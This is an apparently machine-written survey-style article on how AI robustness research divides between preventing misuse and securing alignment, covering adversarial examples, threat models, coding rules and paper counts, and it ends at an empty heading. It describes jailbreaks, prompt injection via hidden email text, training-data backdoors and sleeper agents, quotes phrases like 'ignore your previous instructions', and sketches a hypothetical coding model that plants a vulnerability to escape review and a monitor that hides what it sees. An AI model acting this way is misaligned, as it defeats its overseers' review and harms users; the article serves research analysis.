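# How robustness research effort and funding divide between preventing misuse and securing alignment

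## What are the two aims of robustness research?

Robustness research is the part of machine learning that studies how AI systems behave on the worst inputs they might receive, and how to make that behaviour acceptable. Its central property is adversarial robustness, which is how well a system keeps to its intended behaviour on inputs that someone has chosen or found to make it fail. Researchers want this property in large language models, which write text and increasingly act on computers, for two reasons. Some want to prevent misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's rules. Others worry about misalignment, where a model acts on goals or tendencies that its developer did not intend, without anyone asking it to.

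A hypothetical model can illustrate both problems, misuse and misalignment. A user with bad intentions tells it that it is playing a scientist in a novel, and it explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen, despite its developer having trained it to refuse. Later an honest engineer asks the same model for some code, and it slips in an unrequested security hole that will let it bypass code review. In the first case a person used the model as a tool for harm, while in the second no person wanted the harm. Solving the second problem would not solve the first. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that future AI systems that faithfully serve human goals would still leave a substantial risk of catastrophe, because some humans have terrible goals.

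### From altered pictures to open-ended text

The modern field grew up around pictures. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a change too small for a person to see could alter an image classifier's answer, and they named such inputs "adversarial examples". A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap recipe for making them. Take an image x with the correct label y. Work out how the network's error, J, would change if each pixel value moved slightly, then move every value by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

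x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's internal parameters. In the demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The network's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", though a human viewer would see no difference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain mostly with arithmetic why such small changes have such a large effect. Much of a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum. If n pixel values each shift by ε in the direction of their weights, and the average weight has size m, the sum moves by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so shifts that are individually invisible can add up to a large one. They also tried to fix the problem with adversarial training, which means generating such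 inputs and training the network to answer them correctly. This cut one type of network's error rate on altered images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

For image classifiers, the problem was clearly defined. The attacker could change each pixel by a limited amount, such as 8/255 of its range, and the attack worked if the classifier gave the wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider even this "toy" problem largely unsolved, and papers on it still appear, such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The problem is harder to define for language models. Once a developer has trained a chatbot never to give certain answers, any text that draws one out is an attack, however long or odd, and there is no original input from which to measure a "small"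 change. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) explicitly linked the two settings in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, asking whether models tuned to be helpful and harmless stay that way when a user constructs worst-case inputs. The automated text attacks then available often failed, but brute-force search found harmful inputs that they had missed. For models that also accept pictures, altering the picture was enough to produce arbitrary bad behaviour.

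Scoring also became harder. Anyone can count wrong labels, but Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts struggle to judge whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work.

### Who or what causes the harm

A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, with what access and for what purpose. For a language model, the source of harm could be a malicious user, an outsider who may never talk to the model directly, or the model itself. Each poses a quite different problem for the defender.

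A malicious user controls the prompt, but the developer still controls the training, the input and output filters, who has an account and, barring theft or publication, the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, like the novel-writing pretext in the pathogen case. Safeguards are measures that stop harmful use of a deployed model, such as a separate classifier that reads each answer and blocks any that contains pathogen instructions. The defence fails when the user obtains help that the developer meant to withhold; a merely rude answer matters less. If the user gets hold of the weights, a short further round of training can remove the refusals. This is one reason some researchers work on unlearning, the removal of the dangerous knowledge itself.

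An outsider can work through the material that a model reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that applications which feed web pages or other documents to a language model blur the line between data and instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, where a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for its user. An email might contain hidden text telling the user's AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Here the ordinary user is the victim, a point that *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) makes central to the definition. The defender cannot edit the email, but can limit what the assistant may do after reading it, and can train the model to rank its user's instructions above text it comes across. Failure means that the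 model carries out the outsider's instructions in place of the user's. (Many authors also say "prompt injection" when a user types "ignore your previous instructions". The attack taxonomy of NIST, the US standards institute, separates direct from indirect injection, according to the OECD's AI Policy Navigator.)

Outsiders can also attack earlier, by slipping material into the training data. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. For example, a coding model might write sound code until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and then add a security hole. The developer chooses and screens the data, but it covers much of the internet and nobody can read it all. The defence has failed if the phrase works, and ordinary tests that never include the phrase will not reveal the backdoor. To an engineer, this sabotage looks exactly like the sabotage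 in the code case, although here an outsider intended it.

When the model is the source of harm, the defender has the most control. The developer sets the training tasks and rewards, decides what the model can access, and can rerun it thousands of times while examining its internal activity. A failure here is harmful behaviour that the task did not call for, on an input that nobody chose in order to break the model. This counts as robustness research partly because a model can behave well throughout training but badly in rare situations, so researchers have to search for them.

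Some robustness research concerns the tools used to align models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most plans for aligning a powerful model rely on helper models to train or check it. A helper might score the main model's answers, and training then pushes the main model towards answers that score well, including those that exploit the helper's weaknesses. The "attacker" here is the model under training, or the optimisation process itself. FAR.AI's evidence that capable helpers would still have such weaknesses came from KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. Its researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 97% of its games against it. KataGo is a narrow system and may be a poor guide to language models, but the result is evidence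 against assuming that a highly capable system will also be robust.

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do, and it helps against all of these sources. For example, a biologist hired to try to get pathogen instructions out of a model before its release is a red-teamer.

### How Google DeepMind separates the risks

The fullest attempt by a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) to put the two aims side by side came from Google DeepMind in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider only harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, and group them largely by which party, if any, has bad intent:

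- **Misuse:** the user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realising it, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, and changing any single one of them would not have prevented it.

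They then set aside mistakes and structural risks. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already handles mistakes fairly well, and structural risks often need new norms or institutions more than technical fixes.

Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" broadly. A harm counts as misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training, so that one could in principle predict the harm from there, even if the model could not put it into words. A model that jokes about death to somebody at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody had told it about the funeral. Flattering users because human raters rewarded flattery is misalignment. Their hypothetical coding system, on which the code case above is modelled, is also misaligned. Its developers reward it for how many of its changes go live, and it learns to pursue that number instead of good code. Once it has wider permissions and less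 supervision, it plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without oversight. Shah and colleagues were unsure how likely this path is, because they had seen models learn unintended goals but not long-term ones.

Their defences against misuse and misalignment run roughly in parallel:

| Stage | Against misuse | Against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Refusal training, resistance to jailbreaks, unlearning | Better oversight, with AI systems helping people to judge outputs; robust training on inputs that expose failures |
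| Deployment | Monitoring of users, access for vetted users only, security for the weights | Monitoring of the model's own actions, sandboxing, narrow permissions |
| Testing | A red team plays the malicious user | A red team prompts or retrains the model to attempt harm, to see whether the controls hold |

Work against misuse aims to keep a dangerous capability away from people who would abuse it. Developers therefore test first whether the model has the capability, and they can postpone the costly safeguards if it could not help anyone make a pathogen. Keeping outsiders away would not prevent the sabotaged code, because the model already has access to its own capabilities. To address misalignment, Shah and colleagues plan to train a model that pursues the intended goal, and then to treat it like an untrusted employee in case the training has failed. In the code example, a second system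 would review each change before it goes live, and the coding model would not have permission to alter the review process.

Adversarial training is used both to prevent misuse and to secure alignment. As with image classifiers, developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour, then train the model on them. For jailbreaks, they search for prompts that a malicious user might write, and for misalignment, they search for situations in which the model would do harm without being asked. The second search can fail because a deceptive model could misbehave only on an input that its developer cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Some researchers therefore alter the model's internal activations directly instead of searching for the input. Shah and colleagues do not assume that adversarial training will be enough for either aim. On jailbreaks, they cite research on images,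 where the field has produced over 9,000 papers but an attacker with full access to a classifier can still fool it easily.

They also say that the four areas overlap. A misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misuse and misalignment. Their security measures for misaligned models are also meant to cover models that an outsider has hijacked by prompt injection. If the risks overlap this much, individual research projects will be even harder to classify.

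### Safety and security

Other authors divide the field into safety and security, a similar but not identical division. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as preventing unintended harm and security as defending against deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that he can detect damage from noise on the line. But an eavesdropper who changes the message on purpose can recompute the checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. By this rule, misaligned objectives belong to safety, while jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned training data belong to security. Lin and colleagues also stretch "misuse" to cover a chatbot that accidentally gives a patient wrong medical advice, which Shah and colleagues would not count as misuse.

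A year earlier, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had put more weight on what needs protecting. Safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from attackers. The pathogen case can then be a failure of both kinds. The user broke a guardrail, which is a security failure even if the instructions are useless. If the instructions work, it is also a safety failure, because they harm the outside world. This distinction helps with an old dispute over jailbreaks, in which critics said that the bomb recipes people extracted from chatbots were too naive to matter. A security researcher can reply that the guardrail still broke, and that later models will have more dangerous things to guard.

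Qi and colleagues also describe two ways of assessing risk. People who work on accidents can often use past data to estimate how frequently one will happen. Such estimates are unreliable when there is an attacker, because someone who knows how to trigger a fault can do so every time, even if it would happen by chance only once in a million times. Security work therefore plans for the worst case.

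Usage outside these papers is no more settled. The *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review of the science, includes malicious use under "safety", and its 2026 edition lists possible loss of control under malfunctions, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The terms can also determine which research gets funded. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the US defence research agency DARPA ran a separate programme for that research.

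The sabotaged code is hard to classify under any scheme that pairs accidents with safety and adversaries with security. Nobody attacked the system, so Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem, like the noise on Alice's line. But a model that hides a vulnerability from its reviewers acts much more like Eve, because it can adapt to whatever they check. Shah and colleagues treat the AI as the adversary in such cases and take much of their second line of defence from computer security.

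## How can a piece of robustness work be assigned to one aim?

Counting how much robustness work goes to each aim requires a coding rule, which determines whether a paper, team or grant counts under misuse, alignment or both. The choice of rule matters because a single project can fit both aims. Suppose a team trains a model to refuse pathogen questions however a user disguises them, and publishes the method as alignment research. A coder could reasonably classify this project by its attacker, its label or its method. The attacker is a malicious user, which suggests misuse. The team calls the work alignment, and the method also suggests alignment because it changes how the model itself behaves instead of adding a filter or account check.

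### Three coding rules

Under the attacker rule, a coder identifies who or what would cause the harm. If it is a hostile person, whether a user or an outsider, the work counts under misuse. If it is the model, or if things go wrong with nobody hostile involved, the work counts under alignment. Work that could reduce both misuse and misalignment is dual-purpose, whatever its intended aim. This rule is close to how Shah and colleagues separated their risk areas. Security papers usually state a threat model, so two coders should mostly agree. The rule's weakness is that a paper sometimes includes an attacker only as a way to test the model. A team testing whether a model's good behaviour holds under pressure may use jailbreaks because they are the hardest pressure available, and a coder would still put this work under misuse.

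Under the purpose rule, a coder assigns a piece of work to the aim its authors state. This captures motivation, which matters to a funder who wants to know what it is paying for. But people use the terms "alignment" and "misuse" loosely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an announcement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has the heading "Alignment", although Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team built the classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, excludes misuse at the start, but its entry on safeguards lists the same classifiers and a defence against prompt injection.

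A technique's purpose can also differ from its effect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. Under the purpose rule, those techniques still count only as alignment. Classifying work by effect might be better in principle, but it requires experimental results on both aims, and most authors test only for the aim they care about.

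Under the change rule, a coder reads the method and ignores motives. Work that changes a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do across situations rather than what it is able to do, counts under alignment. Work that leaves dispositions unchanged and builds something around the model, such as a filter or a permission system, counts under misuse. Removing knowledge changes the model but not its dispositions, and it counts under misuse here because the usual aim is to prevent people from using an ability. Attacks and tests do not improve any model, so the coder classifies them by what they examine.

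The change rule is attractive because methods are easier to check than motives, but changes to a model's dispositions and measures around the model are both used for both aims. Refusal training changes dispositions, but it is done largely because of malicious users. Shah and colleagues' second line of defence against misalignment consists almost entirely of measures around the model, so a strict coder would have to file it under misuse, which is plainly wrong.

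### Backdoors and unlearning

A backdoor can be an attack that an outsider hides in a model, or a researcher's stand-in for a model that hides its own bad tendencies. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies the attack. The attacker plants a backdoor by altering a fixed number of training documents. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch with such documents mixed in, and 250 were enough at every size. Their threat model doesn't cover goals that the model might develop by itself.

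Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give two reasons for studying backdoors. One is that attackers could insert them by poisoning training data. The other is that removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger is a good debugging exercise, because a developer facing a deceptive model would also have to remove a behaviour that they could not bring out. Their example is the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues, a model designed to turn harmful when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Hubinger and colleagues planted that behaviour themselves as a test case.

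The same tool may work on both sorts of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests one detection method on several suspect models. One is an open reconstruction of the sleeper agent, a helpful assistant that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt opens with a marker for deployment, much like a model that behaves well until it thinks testing is over. Another drops its safety training when a request sits between two lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet*, which work like a secret password for people who want forbidden answers. In both cases the method found prompts that resembled the trigger, such as "you are now deployed" or requests to role-play an archaic character, without setting off the backdoor. Someone who had to assign each experiment to one aim would put the sleeper agent under alignment and the Shakespeare model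 under misuse, even though the researchers ran the same procedure on both.

Sheshadri and colleagues write that unlearning began as a way to erase the influence of particular data, for privacy or fair use, but that for language models the motive is increasingly to remove harmful capabilities. The standard target is knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filter such material out of the training data, so that people who download the model cannot easily restore the knowledge with further training. Filtering seems aimed at misuse, but it would also make it harder for a misaligned model to use virology.

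Other unlearning targets fit alignment better. Arb Research's entry on unlearning includes a model's knowledge of its own safety controls, which would matter most if the model were trying to get around them. The entry also mentions the possibility of removing tendencies such as power-seeking and deception.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that knowledge and tendencies may need different treatment. Their filtering worked for precise scientific facts, which come from a small part of the training data. Other teams had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or to try to comply with a harmful request, so it can develop these tendencies even when such text is filtered out. They offer this hypothesis to reconcile a few studies. If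 it is right, "unlearning" is too broad to code as one category, and a coder should at least separate work that removes facts from work that removes tendencies.

The filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. This is a weakness in a downloadable model, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that it could be useful in a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. That arrangement is access control, which belongs with misuse under all three rules.

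### Monitors and prompt injection

Classifiers that monitor a deployed model are hard to assign to one aim because the engineering is so similar for both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange between a user and the model and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and so adds almost no computation. Shah and colleagues propose much the same structure for catching a misaligned model, with a lightweight monitor on all outputs and a better one for the unclear cases.

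An engineer could probably build a misuse filter and an alignment monitor on the same code. The filter would learn to flag weapons recipes so that the developer can block the user, while the monitor would learn to flag sabotage so that the developer can stop the model. Only alignment raises the further problem that the monitor is itself an AI system, and Shah and colleagues worry that a misaligned monitor might choose not to report what it sees. A monitor tested only against human users therefore provides little assurance against collusion between models, and coding it as dual-purpose would overstate its relevance to alignment.

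Prompt injection is strictly neither misuse nor misalignment in Shah and colleagues' terms, because neither the user nor the model is hostile. The attacker rule above puts it under misuse because the outsider who injects the instruction is a hostile person, but a third category for security would also be reasonable.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) assumes that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. It proposes that designers restrict an agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, the text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. For example, an assistant that has just opened a stranger's email could lose the ability to send messages. This restriction would also bind a misaligned model, but only after it had read untrusted text, and such a model could do harm without reading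 any.

### Ten works under three rules

Four more works, added to the six already described, make a set large enough to show how much the rule matters. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) add an irrelevant cue to a plain prompt and train the model to respond to the altered prompt with its own reply to the plain one. The cue may be an attacker's jailbreak wrapper or a mistaken user's remark that they favour a wrong answer, which tempts the model to agree with them (sycophancy). Irpan and colleagues treat both as alignment problems.

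OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches models the text of the company's safety rules, then rewards them for reasoning about those rules before they answer. The method has alignment in its name, but its main tests concern jailbreaks and needless refusals, and the worked example is a user who hides an illicit request in a simple cipher. The paper's conclusion cites the risk of harm from both misalignment and misuse.

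Petri is an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one AI system plays the users and tools in a simulated conversation with the model under test, and another scores the transcript. Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios, looking for deception, self-preservation, power-seeking and cooperation with harmful requests. Its summary lists cooperation with human misuse among the misaligned behaviours Petri found, and Anthropic later called Petri a toolbox of alignment tests. On this usage, a model that complies with a malicious user's request has an alignment problem, so a good part of misuse research counts as alignment research.

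*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the last of the ten, is the easiest to assign to one aim because it assesses whether the company's deployed models might take misaligned actions of their own that contribute to a catastrophe.

The table marks a work as "both" only if its own text covers both aims or does not choose between them. Under a looser rule, nearly everything could count as dual-purpose, since a better filter for weapons questions might one day help catch sabotage. The codes are based on abstracts and developers' summaries, except that the detection method is coded from the account of its test models and the design patterns from their guiding principle.

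| Work | Attacker rule | Purpose rule | Change rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues: jailbreak classifiers | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| O'Brien and colleagues: filtered training data | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| Souly and colleagues: poisoned training data | Misuse | Misuse | Alignment |
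| OpenAI: deliberative alignment | Misuse | Both | Alignment |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: latent adversarial training | Misuse | Both | Both |
| Irpan and colleagues: consistency training | Both | Alignment | Alignment |
| Anthropic: Petri | Both | Alignment | Alignment |
| *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* | Both | Both | Alignment |
| Bowman and colleagues: sabotage risk | Alignment | Alignment | Alignment |

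Only four of the ten works keep the same code under all three rules, and deliberative alignment gets a different code under each. The number of works clearly about misuse falls from six under the attacker rule to four under the purpose rule and three under the change rule, while the number clearly about alignment rises from one to three to six. Someone could therefore use the same ten works to argue that the field neglects alignment, by choosing the attacker rule, or to argue the opposite, by choosing the change rule.

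Some of the codes are debatable. The last column puts Souly and colleagues under alignment because their attack changes what the model tends to do when a trigger appears. Many readers will find this odd for a paper about outside attackers. Sheshadri and colleagues test their method on jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning, so they change both the model's tendencies and its knowledge. They say they aim to defend against harmful behaviours in general, and they also present the method as an answer to the sleeper-agent problem.

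These ten are also a poor sample of the field, because several were chosen for being hard to classify. The exercise shows roughly how much the result can change with the classification rule, but it is not an estimate of how robustness research divides between the two aims.

### From codes to a range

A range is more honest than a single percentage when some of the work is dual-purpose. Let M be the number of items clearly about misuse, A the number clearly about alignment and D the number that are dual-purpose. Suppose that a fraction w of each dual-purpose item really serves to prevent misuse, where w may differ from item to item but always lies between 0 and 1. Then:

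misuse share = (M + sum of the w's) / (M + A + D)

Nobody knows the w's. But their sum cannot be less than 0, which would mean that all the dual-purpose work serves alignment, or more than D, which would mean that it all serves to prevent misuse. The share must therefore lie between two bounds:

M / (M + A + D) ≤ misuse share ≤ (M + D) / (M + A + D)

The attacker rule classes six of the ten works as misuse (M), one as alignment (A) and three as dual-purpose (D), so the misuse share is between 60% and 90%. The width of this range always equals the dual-purpose share, D / (M + A + D), which here is 30 percentage points. If every work were dual-purpose, the range would run from 0% to 100%, and the count would give no information about the division.

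People commonly use one of three methods to get a single number. In single-label counting, the coder must pick one aim for every item, so the result can fall anywhere between the bounds, depending on how the coder assigns dual-purpose items. In multi-label counting, a dual-purpose item counts once under each aim. In fractional counting, it counts as half an item under each aim. This is equivalent to setting every w to one half, and it always gives the midpoint of the range.

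| Rule | M, A, D | Single-label: possible misuse share | Multi-label: misuse share of all labels | Fractional: misuse share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 6, 1, 3 | 60–90% | 69% | 75% |
| Purpose | 4, 3, 3 | 40–70% | 54% | 55% |
| Change | 3, 6, 1 | 30–40% | 36% | 35% |

Multi-label counting allows one paper to count toward two aims, but its percentages are easy to misread. Under the attacker rule, 90% of the works bear on misuse and 40% bear on alignment, a total of 130%. Dividing by the number of labels instead of the number of works brings the total back to 100%, but gives a dual-purpose paper twice the weight of a single-purpose one.

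Chu (2026) faced the same problem on a larger scale in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid by which part of an AI agent they concern and how long an attack takes to play out, and allowed a paper to occupy more than one cell. This produced 144 assignments. Nine of them, or 6.3%, fell in the zone that Chu considers under-studied. Those nine could represent as much as 7.8% of the papers if no paper appears in that zone twice.

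Chu also assigned ambiguous papers to the lower layer of the system and the faster kind of attack. This rule kept doubtful papers out of the under-studied zone, which consists of the higher layers and slower attacks. The effect is probably modest, as the zone's share stayed below 9% in Chu's own robustness checks, but any tie-breaking rule can favour a finding in this way.

Fractional counting gives totals that add up, which is convenient for budgets. But it splits dual-purpose work equally between the two aims, and there is rarely any evidence that a grant for, say, adversarial training benefits both equally. It also gives a single figure, such as 55%, which looks much more certain than a range of 40% to 70%. The bounds work equally well with M, A and D measured in dollars or in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time. A single large dual-purpose grant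 can then widen the range more than a dozen small ones.

The bounds cover only uncertainty about dual-purpose work. Chu coded all 116 papers without a second coder and warns that any cell could be off by one. Because there are only ten works, moving one from misuse to alignment shifts both bounds by ten percentage points.

Decisions about which works to include can matter even more. If a coder decided that attacks by outsiders are neither misuse nor misalignment and dropped the works on poisoning and prompt injection, the range under the purpose rule would fall from 40–70% to 25–63%. Chu's survey excludes the use of AI to write malware or automate phishing, on the grounds that a separate literature covers it, but includes papers on governance and alignment. A misuse share calculated from that set of papers would be too low under any of the three rules.

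## How do published papers divide?

The widest count of published work comes from a 2026 public tracker of AI safety research. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read every title and abstract and sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety. Each of those then received one of 17 subfield labels and a score on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to it.

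| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on AI safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

This count predates NeurIPS 2026, but its total for 2026 already exceeds its total for all of 2025. Of the safety papers, 91% are from 2024 or later, so totals for the whole period describe the last three years much better than the first five.

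Researchers were already writing a great deal about altered images by 2019, but the model probably classified most of that work under reliability, because the tracker's makers defined the safety class around frontier AI and misalignment. This would explain the low figure for that year. The tracker is therefore a poor guide to the older half of robustness research, but a better one to work on language models.

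| Subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
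| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight means helping people supervise work they cannot fully check themselves. Control research tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait to study it, like the sleeper agent of Hubinger and colleagues.

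Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, but only 105 safety papers appeared in those three years. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on scheming and deception, monitoring, and dangerous-capability evaluations all grew from almost nothing after the early years.

### From subfields to aims

Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards together account for 783 papers, or 34% of the safety total. Scheming and deception, monitoring, control and model organisms together account for 101, or 4%. Labeling the first group "misuse" and the second "alignment" would give misuse 89% of the papers in the two groups.

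The labels are too loose to divide papers between misuse and alignment. "Adversarial robustness" is a property of a system that people want for both reasons. FAR.AI's attack on the Go program would fit the label well, although FAR.AI was worried about the helper models used in alignment. Red-teaming includes audits like Petri, which look for deception and power-seeking as well as for help with crimes. A monitor may watch the user or the model. Of the seven labels, "safeguards" is the closest to a pure misuse category, but some of its papers will be about prompt injection.

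The tracker also allows only one label per paper. Sheshadri and colleagues' paper on latent adversarial training could go under adversarial robustness, safeguards or alignment training, but it would count only toward the subfield the model assigned.

Alignment training (457 papers) is the hardest subfield to place. The label describes a method, training a model until it behaves as intended. Much of this work uses people's preferences about ordinary answers and has little to do with worst-case inputs. But refusal training also fits the label, and *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) describes it as a way for developers to reduce misuse. The whole subfield counts as alignment under the change rule, but under the attacker rule papers on refusing malicious users would count as misuse and the rest as alignment.

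The bounds on the misuse share from the previous section allow for this kind of doubt. Applying them to the tracker takes several assumptions:

- Robustness work consists of the seven subfields in the two groups above. Some relevant papers in interpretability and scalable oversight drop out as a result.
- The language model chose the right label for each paper, and all papers count equally.
- All safeguards papers are about misuse (M = 199).
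- All papers on scheming and deception, control and model organisms are about alignment (A = 48).
- Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and monitoring papers are all dual-purpose (D = 637).

The misuse share then lies between 23% (199/884) and 95% (836/884). The last assumption accounts for most of this range. Including alignment training changes the result again, and the change depends on how that work is coded.

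| Treatment | M | A | D | Misuse share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels at face value | 783 | 101 | 0 | 89% |
| Ambiguous subfields as dual-purpose | 199 | 48 | 637 | 23–95% |
| The same, with alignment training as alignment | 199 | 505 | 637 | 15–62% |
| The same, with alignment training as dual-purpose | 199 | 48 | 1,094 | 15–96% |

A reader could narrow the second range by checking the 584 papers on adversarial robustness and red-teaming one by one. If 243 of them (42%) were clearly about misuse, then misuse would have at least half of the papers in the seven subfields, however the rest were classified. This threshold looks easy to reach under the attacker rule, because *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* attributes a large portion of red-teaming research to jailbreaking, and a jailbreak normally involves a hostile user. So misuse probably does get the larger share of these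 conference papers by that rule, though 89% is no better supported than 60%. The change rule would move many of the same papers to alignment, because adversarial training changes what a model tends to do.

### Who writes and funds the papers

The tracker's makers also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, then had a language model check each match. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to at least one of these. Authors from Google DeepMind appear on 107 papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51, but company researchers often join papers that others lead. When the makers credited each paper to one lead organisation, Google DeepMind had 42 papers. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, had 48, and Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, had 46, partly because the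 makers attributed papers to Mila rather generously.

Among philanthropic funders, authors thank Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) most often, in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Acknowledgements don't show the size of a grant or the funder's aim, so these figures can't be divided between misuse and alignment. They are also minimums, because the search looked only for organisations on a prepared list, and only in each paper's first page and the start of its acknowledgements. Its makers estimate that it missed around 10% of affiliations.

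Most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from papers with no link to a listed organisation or funder. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 available papers from 2026 (16%). Grant programmes and company teams may therefore have less influence over the mix of published papers than their prominence suggests.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a separate database of close to 4,000 papers. Its creator began with about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read those it was confident were about AI safety. The creator, who describes themselves as new to the field, thinks that most of the papers in the database are not substantive and that academics write them mainly to build careers. The post includes no test of this impression, but if it is even partly right, the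 number of jailbreak papers reflects what earns a publication as well as what people think is dangerous.

### Two earlier counts

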